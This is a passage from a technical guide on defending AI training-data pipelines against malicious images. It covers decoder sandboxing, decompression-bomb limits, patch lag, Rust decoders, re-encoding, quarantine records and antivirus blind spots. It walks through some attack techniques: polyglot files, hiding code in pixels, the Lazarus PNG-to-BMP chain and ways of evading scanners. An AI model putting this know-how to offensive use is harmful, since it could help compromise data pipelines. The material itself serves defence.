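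Configuration can matter as much as the choice of tool. Daytona, one of the products in the same study, starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's system-call filter. Operators should check which restrictions are in force on a running worker. On Linux, the status file for each thread under `/proc` shows `Seccomp: 2` when a filter is active. Checking only the main thread can mislead, because in Cloud Hypervisor that thread had no filter but the other 32 did.

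### How many images to give each worker

An operator can start a new worker for every image or let one worker decode many. If starting a worker takes c seconds of processor time and the worker handles b images, a machine that receives 950 images a second needs

950 × c ÷ b cores

just to start workers. At an assumed 50 ms per start and one image per worker, this comes to 47.5 cores. The rest of the job needs only about 9.5, at the 100 images a second per core that img2dataset reports, so isolation would cost five times as much as the work itself.

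The measured overhead is much lower. RLBox took about 2 ms to create a separate process for a decoder, and creating these processes would occupy 1.9 cores. Most JPEGs took up to 41% longer to decode in that process than without isolation, although the test reserved a processor core for the sandboxes. Even if decoding accounted for all of the 9.5 cores, this slowdown would add about 3.9, for a total of under 6 extra cores instead of 48.

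In-process isolation slowed decoding by 23–32% for most JPEGs and by 2–49% for PNGs. For heavily compressed JPEGs, the slowdown was about 80% in-process and 140% with a separate process, but these images decode so quickly that the difference was less than 1.5 ms per image. Each in-process sandbox used 1.6 MB of memory, and each separate process used 2.4 MB.

Larger batches reduce startup overhead but let a compromised worker falsify more images, because it can return false pixels for every later image in its batch. Suppose again that an attacker controls 40,000 of LAION-400M's 413 million images, this time scattered at random, and that each one takes over the worker that decodes it. The last column shows the share of the dataset's other images that the attacker could falsify.

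| Images per worker | Cores for startup at 50 ms | Cores for startup at 2 ms | Other images at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 1.9 | none |
| 10 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 (one shard) | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 36% |

With p as the share of images that the attacker controls, the last column is

1 − (1 − e^(−pb)) ÷ (pb),

which is close to pb ÷ 2 for small batches. One crafted image in 10,000 is enough to reach more than a third of the dataset if each worker handles a whole shard. If the worker also writes the shard, the attacker can alter the earlier pictures too.

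At 2 ms, using a separate worker for each image is practical, and Hacktron likewise recommends short-lived sandboxes for image processing. Wang and Zheng describe a method that takes even less compute. A parent process loads the decoder once and then makes confined copies of itself, which share its memory until they change it. They made about 1,900 copies a second, so 950 images a second would take about half a core. The parent must never open an untrusted file. Every copy also has the same memory addresses as its parent, which weakens ASLR, so the supervisor should restart the parent regularly.

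For a large crawl, a good arrangement is to run these single-image workers inside one Firecracker virtual machine per shard. Using a separate worker for each image keeps a malicious file from affecting the other images. If an attacker uses a kernel flaw to escape from a worker, the virtual machine still protects the operator's other systems. Starting the virtual machine takes about 0.1 seconds per 10,000 images. A program outside the virtual machine should collect the finished shard, so that the virtual machine never needs storage credentials.

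RLBox suits C++ programs, where adding it took a little over two days and about 180 lines of code per library. The Firefox team had to check returned values in about 100 places. For a Python pipeline, a separate process is probably simpler, because the supervisor has only one reply to check.

### Decompression bombs

Isolation alone does not stop a file from using all of a machine's memory. A JPEG's header stores the width and height as 16-bit numbers, so each can be up to 65,535. At three bytes per pixel, the largest picture would need

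65,535 × 65,535 × 3 = 12,884,508,675 bytes,

or 12.9 GB. Pillow needs more because it stores four bytes for each RGB pixel, as the figures in Pillow's *Limits* imply, and would use about 17.2 GB.

Limiting download size does not prevent this, because a 20 MB PNG at maximum compression could expand to more than 20 GB.

Pillow therefore checks the number of pixels when it reads the header, before it decodes the picture. The setting is `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`. A warning preserved on Wikimedia's issue tracker gives the default as 89,478,485 pixels, although operators should check the value in their installed version. With this default, Pillow behaves as follows:

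- **Up to 89,478,485 pixels:** it opens the image normally.
- **Above 89,478,485:** it issues a warning but still opens the image.
- **Above 178,956,970, twice the limit:** it raises an error and refuses the image.

A picture just below the error threshold takes up about 716 MB of memory in Pillow, so 40 workers opening such pictures at once would need nearly 29 GB.

The Wikimedia record shows that a warning is not enough to prevent a crash. In a test with an old version of Pillow, an engineer sent a PNG with 50.6 billion pixels to Thumbor, a service that makes thumbnails. Pillow printed its warning, but Thumbor tried to resize the picture and crashed. Setting Thumbor's maximum width and height did not help, apparently because those settings applied only to the thumbnail. Operators should test whether a size limit in any image tool applies to the original picture.

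One line of Python turns the warning into an error:

`warnings.simplefilter("error", Image.DecompressionBombWarning)`

A pipeline that shrinks everything to 256 pixels can also set a lower pixel limit. Most phone photographs have fewer than 50 million pixels, and a picture of that size takes up 200 MB in Pillow. Datasets of maps or scans may need a higher limit. A change proposed on GitHub would add a setting for this to Ray Data, a library for loading training data. Pillow's developers advise against ever setting the limit to `None` in production, which removes it, but a higher limit still gives some protection.

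### What a pixel limit misses

Pillow's limit compares the width times the height of one picture with a maximum. Several kinds of file can exhaust a machine without exceeding it:

- **Many frames:** an animation with 1,000 frames of 10 million pixels each is within the limit, but a program that keeps every frame in Pillow would need 40 GB. A photograph pipeline can reject animations or read only the first frame.
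- **Nested structures:** a TIFF can contain a long chain of directories, which the decoder may follow before it reaches any pixels.
- **Compressed metadata:** PNG text can be compressed too, so a small chunk may expand enormously. Pillow has separate limits for it, `MAX_TEXT_CHUNK` and `MAX_TEXT_MEMORY`.
- **Compression around the picture:** a format may compress its data again with a general-purpose method, and the decoder may expand all of it regardless of the dimensions in the header.

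The last case caused CVE-2026-40192. FITS, an astronomy format, can hold a picture compressed with gzip. According to Pillow's *12.2.0* (2026) release notes, Pillow decompressed this data without limiting how much it read. A file whose header declared a tiny picture could therefore fill the memory when decompressed. The fault had been present since version 10.3.0. Pillow now reads only as much as the picture needs.

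Three months later, Pillow's *12.3.0* (2026) release notes listed more bombs, in PDF data, fonts and GD, a format that `Image.open()` does not open. They also described an EPS file that made Pillow search backwards through the same data forever. Such a file uses hardly any memory, so only a time limit stops it. An allowlist of JPEG and PNG keeps out the FITS and EPS files, but operators still need limits in case the JPEG and PNG decoders have undiscovered faults.

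### Limits on memory, time and size

For a worker that decodes one photograph, these values are reasonable starting points:

| Resource | Starting limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded file | 20 MB | Matches the downloader's cap |
| Pixels | 50 million | 200 MB in Pillow |
| Memory | 1 GB | Leaves room for the decoder's working data |
| Processor time | 2 seconds | About 200 times the average per image |
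| Total time | 10 seconds | Stops a worker that waits without using the processor |

The memory limit has to be well above the size of the decoded image. A decoder for progressive JPEGs, which store an image in several passes, may need two extra bytes per channel for each pixel during decoding. For 50 million pixels in three channels, that is another 300 MB. Before a long run, operators should test the limits on a sample to see which ordinary images exceed them.

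Linux can limit memory with control groups, or cgroups, in which the kernel counts the memory that a group of processes uses. Sandlock avoids cgroups because they usually require more privileges. Its supervisor instead counts the address space that a program requests, which can be much larger than the memory it uses. Wang and Zheng say this is enough for accidental overuse, but that cgroups are stronger against a program trying to exhaust the kernel's memory. Crafted images are closer to the deliberate case, so a crawl should use cgroups where possible.

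Each worker needs its own memory limit, because if the machine as a whole runs out, the kernel may kill a different process, such as the downloader or another worker decoding a harmless image. The machine also needs enough memory for every worker to reach its limit at once, so 40 workers at 1 GB each require 40 GB for decoding alone.

The supervisor has to enforce the time limit from outside the worker. A Python timer inside the worker may not interrupt a C decoder, because Python normally waits for the C function to return before it handles the timer's signal. An attacker who has taken over the worker could also switch the timer off. With a two-second limit, the 40,000 images in the earlier example would waste only about 22 core-hours, even if they all ran until the supervisor stopped them.

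A file that exceeds a limit should count as a rejected image, not a failed job. If the supervisor keeps retrying the same file, one bad image can block a shard indefinitely.

### Late and incomplete patches

Pillow's Photoshop flaw shows why installing a fix is not always enough. Pillow's *12.1.1* (2026) release notes announced the first, incomplete fix on 11 February. The complete fix came on 1 April, so an operator who updated on the first day still had vulnerable code for another 49 days. The February advisory, which Coopersmith passed on, also suggested leaving PSD out of the formats that `Image.open()` accepts as a workaround. Operators who had already restricted Pillow to JPEG and PNG were protected throughout.

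A fix can also appear long before its CVE. Artifex released the Ghostscript version that stops Upload2Shell on 8 September 2026. According to iTnews, pwn.ai asked for a CVE only on 6 November, and it became public on 9 November. For 62 days, a tool that searched installed software for known CVEs had no entry for this flaw. Version numbers can also be misleading, because Linux distributions often add a fix to an older version without changing its main number, so the operator has to check the distribution's security notices.

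Linux distributions add their own delay to security fixes. Pillow fixed a flaw in its reader for McIdas, a weather-satellite format, on 1 July 2026. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2026:48021] Important* (2026) shows that this distribution released its fix on 31 July. Hacktron's AI agents usually needed one to three days to build a working exploit, so an attacker could have had most of July to use one.

Advisories often don't specify whether a flaw can lead to code execution. Pillow's maintainers ask people who report a memory overflow to stop once they have demonstrated it rather than develop it into an attack. An advisory that mentions only a crash may therefore describe a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit. Operators should install fixes for any memory corruption in a format they accept, without waiting for proof that it can be exploited.

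New versions can also introduce faults. A security fix in Pillow 8.2.0 caused the excessive memory use with JPEG 2000 files that version 12.3.0 corrected. Version 12.0.0 introduced the endless loop with EPS files. Such faults are a reason to test an update on a sample of the corpus, but not to delay it for long.

The number of fixes is also rising. Google's *How we're making Chrome and the web safer in the AI Era* reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. An operator whose crawl lasts months will need to rebuild the workers with current software during the run and rely on isolation for protection between updates.

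### Copies that system updates do not reach

Pillow's prebuilt packages, called wheels, include their own C libraries. The change list for Pillow 12.1.0, released in January 2026, includes an update to libpng 1.6.53. On 12 January, the PNG Development Group (2026) released libpng 1.6.54, which fixed a flaw that let the library read beyond its buffer. Installing the new libpng through the operating system replaced the system's copy but left the one inside the Pillow wheel at 1.6.53.

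That flaw affected only programs that called a particular libpng function, so having the old copy did not by itself make a program vulnerable. But a training machine may have separate copies of libpng in the operating system, Pillow, OpenCV and torchvision, and the operator has to check each one.

Since version 12.3.0, Pillow's wheels have included a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components that a scanner can compare with security notices. For older packages, the operator has to check the release notes or inspect the library files. Pinning packages to hashes, which the Pillow project recommends, ensures every worker has the same copies, but someone must update the pins when a fix comes out.

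Alternatively, the operator can use the distribution's own build of Pillow, which normally uses the system's libraries. System updates then also update the decoders, but the operator has to wait for the distribution to package fixes to Pillow itself, as AlmaLinux's users did in July. Either choice works if one person is responsible for following the notices.

The sandbox software needs updates too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of e2b, which is built on Firecracker, defaulted to a Firecracker build that its developers had not changed for 399 days.

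### Decoders in memory-safe languages

Developers can also write the decoder in a memory-safe language. Rust is the usual choice, and Wuffs, a language designed for handling untrusted files, is an alternative. The Wuffs compiler rejects a program unless it can prove that every memory access stays within bounds.

Major browsers and desktops have already switched to Rust decoders for PNG. *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026) reports that Chromium, the basis of Chrome, has used the Rust library image-png by default since August 2025. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) confirms that the team has removed libpng from the shipped browser. GNOME, a Linux desktop, moved most of its applications to Rust decoders in September 2025. Neowin's *Chrome to support much smaller, faster images* reports that Chromium also restored the JPEG XL format,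 which it had dropped, once a Rust decoder was available, though users have to turn it on themselves.

These decoders are also fast. Shnatsel, who writes for the project that maintains image-png, tested 2,848 pictures and reports average speeds in millions of pixels a second:

| Decoder | Language | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | Apple M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-png | Rust | 410.8 | 387.7 |
| zune-png | Rust | 394.6 | 327.6 |
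| wuffs-png | Wuffs | 381.4 | 317.5 |
| spng | C | 298.7 | 209.4 |
| libpng | C | 218.5 | 207.8 |

On both machines, image-png was nearly twice as fast as libpng. The programming language is probably not the reason, since the developers of Blend2D, a C++ graphics library, have announced a PNG decoder that they describe as much faster than the alternatives. They argue that speed depends on how a decoder handles decompression. Tao's *The Fastest, Safest PNG Decoder in the World* attributes part of the Wuffs decoder's speed to decompressing the whole picture into one large buffer, which takes more memory. A memory-safe PNG decoder therefore need not slow the pipeline down, although it may need a higher memory limit.

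Evidence from Android suggests that using Rust makes code much more secure. Google (2025) reports about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code than in the same amount of its C and C++ code. The comparison covers all kinds of Android code, and much of the Rust is newer, so the figure may not apply exactly to image decoders.

Rust code marked `unsafe` can perform operations that the compiler cannot check. The Hacker News (2025) describes a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust decoder for AVIF. Google found it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented an attacker from exploiting it. By contrast, docs.rs' *PNG Decoder/Encoder* states that image-png has no unsafe code and that its developers fuzz it continuously. Operators comparing Rust decoders should check each one for unsafe code and calls to C libraries.

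A memory-safe decoder can still hang or run out of memory, so it needs the same limits as a C decoder. It also has no effect unless the pipeline calls it. img2dataset decodes through OpenCV, so an operator would have to change the tool's decoding step. Most web photographs are JPEGs, so replacing only the PNG decoder would leave C code decoding most of the corpus. GNOME's image loader already uses Rust libraries for most of its formats, and a new pipeline could use the same libraries for JPEG and PNG.

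## Re-encoding images and stripping metadata

Once a worker has returned an image's pixels, the pipeline can discard the downloaded file and write the pixels to a new JPEG. Security companies apply the same idea to office documents and call it content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). In an example from Everfox, which sells CDR software, the software extracts a description of a PDF, immediately discards the original, and builds a new PDF from the description. For an image, the description is just the width, the height and the colour of each pixel.

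Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) drops everything the picture doesn't need, so it removes even payloads nobody has seen before, without having to recognise them as attacks. It also protects against attacks in the compressed data, because an ordinary encoder never writes a new file with malformed tables like those used to exploit the libwebp flaw.

### Which programs it protects

Re-encoding protects every program that opens the new file, such as the training loader, a colleague's image viewer or another laboratory's software if the operator publishes the dataset. It does not protect the machine that decodes the original, because an exploit runs during decoding, before re-encoding begins.

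Re-encoding protects the programs that later read an image only if the attacker cannot control the process that writes the new file. img2dataset decodes and writes in the same process, so an attacker who takes over that process can put anything in the shard, including a second file crafted to exploit the data loader. If one process decodes the image and returns only pixels, and a separate process writes the JPEG, an attacker who takes over the decoding process can change the picture but cannot malform the file.

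The re-encoded files also vary much less than the originals. JPEGs from the web may be progressive or lossless, contain thumbnails, or use four channels, whereas an encoder with fixed settings writes only one kind. The first 623 bytes of every 256-by-256 colour JPEG from the same encoder at the same quality should be identical if it uses the standard compression tables and the usual reduced colour resolution. A pipeline can compare those bytes as it builds a shard. A mismatch probably means an original got into the shard, perhaps because someone changed a setting. An attacker who knows the settings could copy the 623 bytes, so this check catches configuration mistakes but not deliberate attacks.

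### The ImSan test

Koch and colleagues, who surveyed polyglots in real attacks, also built a small CDR tool called ImSan, which opens an image with Pillow and writes it to a new file without any metadata. They ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots drawn at random from their collection, then inspected the new files by hand rather than rely on one of their own detectors. ImSan had removed the second file from all 392. By comparison, their hand-written detection rules had a recall of only 82%.

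By the 3/n rule, 392 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.8%. ImSan's design is better evidence than the count, because Pillow never loads an archive placed after the end of an image and so cannot copy it.

The sample was easier than a real attack in some ways. Koch and colleagues made the polyglots from harmless files, either by appending the second file or by placing it in a comment area, and designed none of them to survive re-encoding. They left commercial CDR tools and ways to evade CDR to future work.

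Tests with harmless samples also can't show whether ImSan would withstand an exploit. The team advises running it in an isolated environment, because a flaw in Pillow could let an attacker take control when ImSan first decodes a malicious image. ImSan lists EPS as a supported format, so an operator who copies this design still needs to check each file's format before decoding it.

### Metadata that survives

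Opening an image in Pillow and saving it again doesn't necessarily remove the metadata. Pillow's security page lists data that can pass into the new file, including EXIF, XMP and IPTC metadata, colour profiles and comments. What survives depends on the output format and the version of Pillow, so operators should test their own settings.

A metadata comment that survives re-encoding is unlikely to harm the decoder, but it may harm a program that uses it later. A web page for browsing the dataset could run a script hidden in the comment, or a badly written database import could treat part of the text as a command. Metadata can also reveal where someone took a photograph, which matters if the operator publishes the dataset.

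Pillow's developers recommend copying the image and emptying its `info` dictionary, where Pillow keeps much of the metadata. They also suggest saving with `exif=b""` and `icc_profile=None`. This works, but the programmer has to remember every kind of metadata, much as a blocklist has to name every dangerous format. It is simpler to build the new image from the pixels alone:

`Image.frombytes("RGB", (width, height), pixels)`

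If the worker that decodes the image returns only dimensions and pixels, the program that writes the new JPEG never receives the original metadata, so the new file has no comment or EXIF data to remove.

Some metadata affects how the picture looks, and the worker has to apply it before discarding it. Phones often store a photograph sideways with an EXIF instruction to rotate it. If the pipeline ignores the instruction, the model will be trained on sideways photographs. A colour profile defines which colours the pixel values represent, and some photographs look duller without it. Converting the pixels to sRGB, the usual colour space on the web, prevents this but requires another C library to read the untrusted profile. An operator who can accept slightly wrong colours can skip the conversion and avoid the risk of an exploit in that library.

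Transparent pixels still have colour values, so a program that drops the transparency may reveal a picture that no viewer of the web page saw. Placing the image on a white background first avoids this.

img2dataset copies EXIF data into the JSON file beside each JPEG, so cleaning the JPEG alone doesn't remove it from the dataset. Setting `extract_exif` to false prevents the copying. An operator who needs one field, such as the date, can convert it to a number in the worker and discard the rest.

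If the JSON has to contain text, a schema can specify which fields are allowed and how long each may be. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends schemas for JSON that crosses a security boundary, but warns that they are not enough to stop unauthorised data. For example, a 60-character camera-model field can satisfy the schema and still contain a command. Captions have the same problem, and text-to-image models need them.

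### Data hidden in the pixels

Steganography means hiding data inside something that looks ordinary. One method uses the lowest bit of each colour value, which changes the value by at most 1 out of 255 and is invisible to the eye. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 such values, enough to hide

196,608 ÷ 8 = 24,576 bytes.

MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, lists several real examples of code hidden in images. The tool Invoke-PSImage can place a script for PowerShell, the Windows command language, in the pixels of a PNG. The hacking group Earth Lusca hid machine code in a BMP, an image format that usually stores pixels uncompressed.

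Saving the same pixels as a PNG preserves any data hidden in them. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression then rounds the result. Together, these steps usually destroy data hidden in the lowest bits. Some hiding methods tolerate these changes but can hold less data.

| Content of the original | Opened in Pillow and saved again | Pixels alone, saved as PNG | Pixels alone, shrunk and saved as JPEG |
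|---|---|---|---|
| Archive after the end of the picture | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Comments, EXIF and colour profile | May survive | Removed | Removed |
| Data in the lowest bits of the pixels | Survives if the new format is lossless | Survives | Usually destroyed |
| Writing visible in the picture | Survives | Survives | Survives if still legible |

In the Diamond Sleet attack, described in text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2023), malicious code that was already running fetched a PNG containing its next stage. The attackers had placed the PNG on three ordinary web services, including Imgur and GitHub. An operator who publishes a lossless dataset could end up hosting such files too.

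### The Lazarus conversion

Converting an image can even do part of an attacker's work. Koch and colleagues describe a 2021 attack linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group:

1. The victim opened a Word document attached to a phishing email, and a macro (a small program inside the document) started.
2. The macro saved a PNG to the disk. The PNG's compressed picture data contained a script, which a search of the file's bytes would not have shown as readable text.
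3. The macro used Windows' own image software to convert the PNG to a BMP. This decompressed the picture data, so the script appeared in the new file as plain text.
4. The macro gave the BMP a .zip extension and opened it with MSHTA, a Windows program that runs web pages as applications. MSHTA tolerates badly formed files, so it could run the script despite the picture data around it.
5. The script installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

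The attackers already had a program running on the victim's computer and used the conversion to hide what it was doing. A training pipeline that made the same conversion would not run the script, because nothing in the pipeline opens pictures with MSHTA. But the case shows that re-encoding does not always remove hidden code. Code in the pixels survives if the new format stores them exactly, and an uncompressed format makes it readable.

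The same thing can happen with uncompressed TIFFs, PNGs saved at compression level 0 and raw arrays, which are files of plain pixel values. Resizing usually scrambles the script, but an image that is already the target size may keep its exact values. If a raw array has no header, the attacker can also choose the file's signature. For example, if the first four colour values are 80, 75, 3 and 4, the file begins like a ZIP archive, and a program that guesses formats from opening bytes may treat it as one. Starting each array with a fixed header prevents this.

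### Flaws in the code that writes images

Writing an image can also corrupt memory. CVE-2026-112393, a flaw in Pillow that dates from 2013, causes a buffer overflow when a program saves a compressed TIFF to memory instead of to disk. The Hacker News notes that services which re-encode uploads commonly save to memory. Programs that build shards often do too, since they can then add the image to the tar archive without creating a temporary file. The people who reported the flaw could crash the program, but needed a second flaw to run code. Pillow 13.0.0 fixes the overflow.

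A pipeline that writes only JPEGs was never exposed to this flaw. But the encoder still processes pixels from an untrusted source, so it should run in a separate, restricted process without internet access or storage credentials. It doesn't need a new process for every image, because it receives only raw pixels and dimensions that the supervisor has already checked. Starting one encoder per shard is a reasonable compromise.

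### Choosing an output format

The PyPI page for img2dataset gives the storage needed for a million images at 256 by 256 pixels. The table also includes raw arrays, at 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 bytes each, and multiplies each figure by 5,800 for a collection the size of LAION-5B.

| Format and setting | Storage per million images | For 5.8 billion | Preserves the pixels exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebP, quality 95 | 23.8 GB | 138 TB | No |
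| JPEG, quality 95 (img2dataset's default) | 29.9 GB | 173 TB | No |
| WebP, quality 100 | 31.0 GB | 180 TB | No |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 54.2 GB | 314 TB | No |
| PNG, compression level 9 | 97.7 GB | 567 TB | Yes |
| PNG, compression level 0 | 187.9 GB | 1,090 TB | Yes |
| Raw array | 196.6 GB | 1,140 TB | Yes |

Uncompressed PNGs should be slightly larger than raw arrays, so PyPI's figures may use binary gigabytes or include some greyscale pictures. Either way, a million small, lossless PNGs at the highest compression take up more than three times as much space as JPEGs at quality 95, and three-quarters as much as the full-size originals, which average about 130 KB each.

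WebP at quality 95 takes 20% less space than JPEG at 95, though part of the saving may come from lower image quality, because the two formats use different quality scales. Loading WebP also requires libwebp. If the shards contain only JPEGs, the loader can use a JPEG-only decoder, which will reject any original WebP file included by mistake.

Saving a picture as a JPEG for a second time adds some error. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a chosen step. Suppose the original strength is 37 and the website's JPEG used steps of 10, which makes it 40. If the pipeline then uses steps of 7, it rounds 40 to 42, and the error grows from 3 to 5. Rounding 37 directly to a multiple of 7 would have given 35, an error of 2.

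At quality 95, common JPEG software uses steps between 1 and 12 for brightness, so the second save usually changes little. Shrinking an image from 1,000 pixels to 256 on each side also hides much of the website's compression error, because it merges about 15 original pixels into one. JPEG at quality 95 is therefore a sensible choice for ordinary photographs. Small print and fine technical drawings suffer more from compression, so an operator who needs them may prefer PNG despite its larger files.

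Operators can avoid a second compression by storing the original files, but then the loader has to open whatever the website sent. img2dataset's `skip_reencode` option is particularly bad for security because the tool still decodes each original, which exposes the download machine, even when it then stores the original bytes. With `resize_mode` set to `no`, the option keeps every original. An operator who wants full-size images can keep that resize setting but leave `skip_reencode` off, so that img2dataset writes a new file for each one.

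### Government rules for importing files

Defence and intelligence agencies have long had to move files from untrusted networks to secret ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pattern for importing data safely. Tutin (2023), whose company sells content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software, summed it up as "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* describes the pattern in more detail. The system converts a complex format into a simple one, then checks that the result has the correct structure and sensible contents. It also prevents active code, such as macros, from running at the destination.

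The worker design from the previous section closely follows this pattern. The worker transforms the file, and the supervisor verifies the result. The supervisor can verify little beyond the dimensions and the number of bytes, since any colour values make a legitimate picture. Converting the file to raw pixels helps protect later software, because raw pixels have no lengths or offsets that contradict one another. It does not show whether the picture would teach a model something false.

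By default, img2dataset transforms images but doesn't verify the result in a separate process, so an attacker who takes over the img2dataset process can bypass any later checks that run inside it.

The NCSC is replacing the import pattern. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new approach treats the whole route as a sequence of functions, each of which builds confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) assumes that attackers can exploit unknown flaws and combine several of them. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. A company with valuable model weights on its training cluster probably fits that description. A university group may not, but it can still separate decoding from writing with little effort.

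GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, distinguishes conversion from sanitisation. Sanitisation removes dangerous content but leaves the rest of the file as intact as possible. The agency considers it less secure than conversion, and says government agencies should convert data that crosses a boundary between security domains. For images, sanitisation could mean deleting a JPEG's EXIF data and comments without decoding the picture. This is fast and doesn't reduce image quality, but a malicious value in the compressed data would still reach the loader.

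The NSA wrote separate guides to inspecting and sanitising JPEG (2012), GIF (2015), TIFF (2017), and PNG and EXIF (2018). The abstracts of the PNG and TIFF guides list the risks as data attack, data hiding and data disclosure. Writing a new JPEG from the pixels alone prevents most data attacks on software that later opens the file. It removes data hidden outside the picture, but may leave data hidden in the pixels. It also prevents disclosure through metadata, such as a photograph's location, but a house number visible in the picture remains.

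The agency also published a standard format for recording what each filter in such a system did to a file. A training pipeline needs a simpler version of this record, because nobody can examine an original after the pipeline discards it. Pillow's developers recommend logging the hash or filename, detected format and dimensions of every image. An operator who also records the decoder and encoder versions can later find every image that passed through a faulty release.

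## Scanning, quarantine and release

After re-encoding, a pipeline has two versions of each picture: the original bytes from the website and a new JPEG made from the pixels. The original may still contain an exploit, and the new JPEG is only as trustworthy as the process that wrote it. An operator therefore needs quarantine, storage that keeps files away from production systems until they pass set checks.

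Official advice to quarantine training data is recent. It was added in March 2026 to joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, advises organisations to keep outside data on dedicated isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security", which they define themselves.

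### States and records

For an image corpus, an operator can define that level as a series of states, with a rule for each move between them:

| Move | Evidence required | Who or what approves it | Added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into *received* | The download finished within its size and time limits | Downloader | Source URL, address after redirects, time, SHA-256 hash, size |
| To *format checked* | The validator accepts the file as a JPEG or PNG | Supervisor | Detected format, compression method, dimensions, validator version |
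| To *decoded in isolation* | A sandboxed worker returned the right number of bytes within its limits | Supervisor | Decoder version, worker build, time and memory used, errors |
| To *re-encoded* | The new JPEG's header matches the fixed settings | Supervisor | Encoder version, hash of the new file |
| To *held* | The shard is complete and every image in it has a full record | Supervisor | Shard name and hash, date the hold ends |
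| To *released* | The hold is over and no open incident involves the software used | A person, for a batch of shards | Approver, date, results of any scans, digital signature |
| To *rejected*, from any state | The file failed a check | The program that ran the check | The rule that failed, any error |

The supervisor that starts the decoding workers also writes their records, because an attacker who took over a worker could otherwise falsely record a normal decode. There are billions of files, so programs have to approve them individually, but a person can review a day's output from a summary of rejection rates, crashes and software versions. If an operator discovers a flaw later, the affected shards go back from *released* to *held*.

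The downloader should be able to add originals to storage but not change or delete them. The supervisor can read them to pass their bytes to workers. Training jobs and ordinary staff accounts should have no access. Even opening a folder can be dangerous. JFrog notes that if it contains a PixelSmash video, the file manager can trigger the flaw by calling FFmpeg to make a thumbnail.

At an assumed 500 bytes per record, the log for 5.8 billion files takes up 2.9 TB, less than half a percent of the space the originals occupy. URLs and some error messages contain text that strangers wrote, so any web page that displays the log must render both as plain text.

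The log also needs protection from later changes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only database, where software can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. The operator signs the dataset on arrival and stores every lasting change, such as a resized picture, as a new entry. A re-encoded JPEG would therefore get its own entry pointing to the original's hash.

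A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since someone signed it. If an attacker had already taken over the process that wrote a shard, the operator would be signing the attacker's version. The signing key should be on a machine that never opens images, or the attacker could sign later changes too.

### What antivirus software adds

Antivirus software compares files with malware signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns from known malicious samples, unlike file signatures, which identify formats. A scan can find an archive from a known attack attached to an image, alerting the operator to the website that served it. It will probably miss a new decoder exploit because the antivirus company doesn't have a sample yet.

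In *Beyond the Hype* (2020), Bridges, Oesch and colleagues tested four leading commercial detectors on 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files. One detector relied on signatures and the other three used machine learning. Each detected between 34% and 55% of the malware, and 37% of it got past all four.

The malware included 199 polyglots, files valid in two formats, which the team made by joining malicious Java archives (JARs) to GIF and JPEG images. None of the four tools detected any of them. The tools also did badly on ordinary malicious JARs, detecting 0%, 9%, 21% and 25%, so the polyglot format may not fully explain the misses. But the format probably helped hide the malware, because at a 25% detection rate the best tool would have caught about 50 of the polyglots.

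*AI ATAC 1* (2023), a later test of commercial detectors, notes that the earlier experiment did not execute files to enable dynamic detection, which judges a program by its behaviour. But Bridges and colleagues report that one of their four tools ran files in its own sandbox and also missed every polyglot.

Koch and colleagues suspect that the detectors identified the polyglots as pictures and never examined the archives, though they could not prove it. A scanner that settles on one format might handle a JPEG joined to a JAR like this:

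1. It compares the file's opening bytes with its list of formats, finds JPEG and stops looking.
2. It applies the checks it has for JPEGs and doesn't start its archive unpacker.
3. It searches the raw bytes for known malware. The code in a JAR is normally compressed, so the pattern it is looking for doesn't appear.
4. It reports the file as clean.

In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov found from the source code of ClamAV, a free scanner, that it checked a file's first 1,024 bytes against format signatures in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. They then joined a harmless TAR archive to a ZIP archive containing a test virus, and 20 of 36 scanners missed the virus. In another test, they added a JPEG's identifying bytes to an infected Linux program, and 10 of the 36 missed the infection.

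Those products are about 15 years old, and their makers have had time to fix those faults, but Jana and Shmatikov's broader argument still applies. A scanner on a mail server has to predict which program each recipient will use to open a file, then interpret the file exactly as that program would, including its bugs. A training pipeline has an easier task because its operator chooses the decoder. Its structural check can also reject an image with an appended archive before the file is scanned, much as Koch and colleagues advise filtering out polyglots first.

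Attackers can also test their files against scanners before publishing them. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a June 2026 case in which attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find ways past them.

### Scanners can be attacked too

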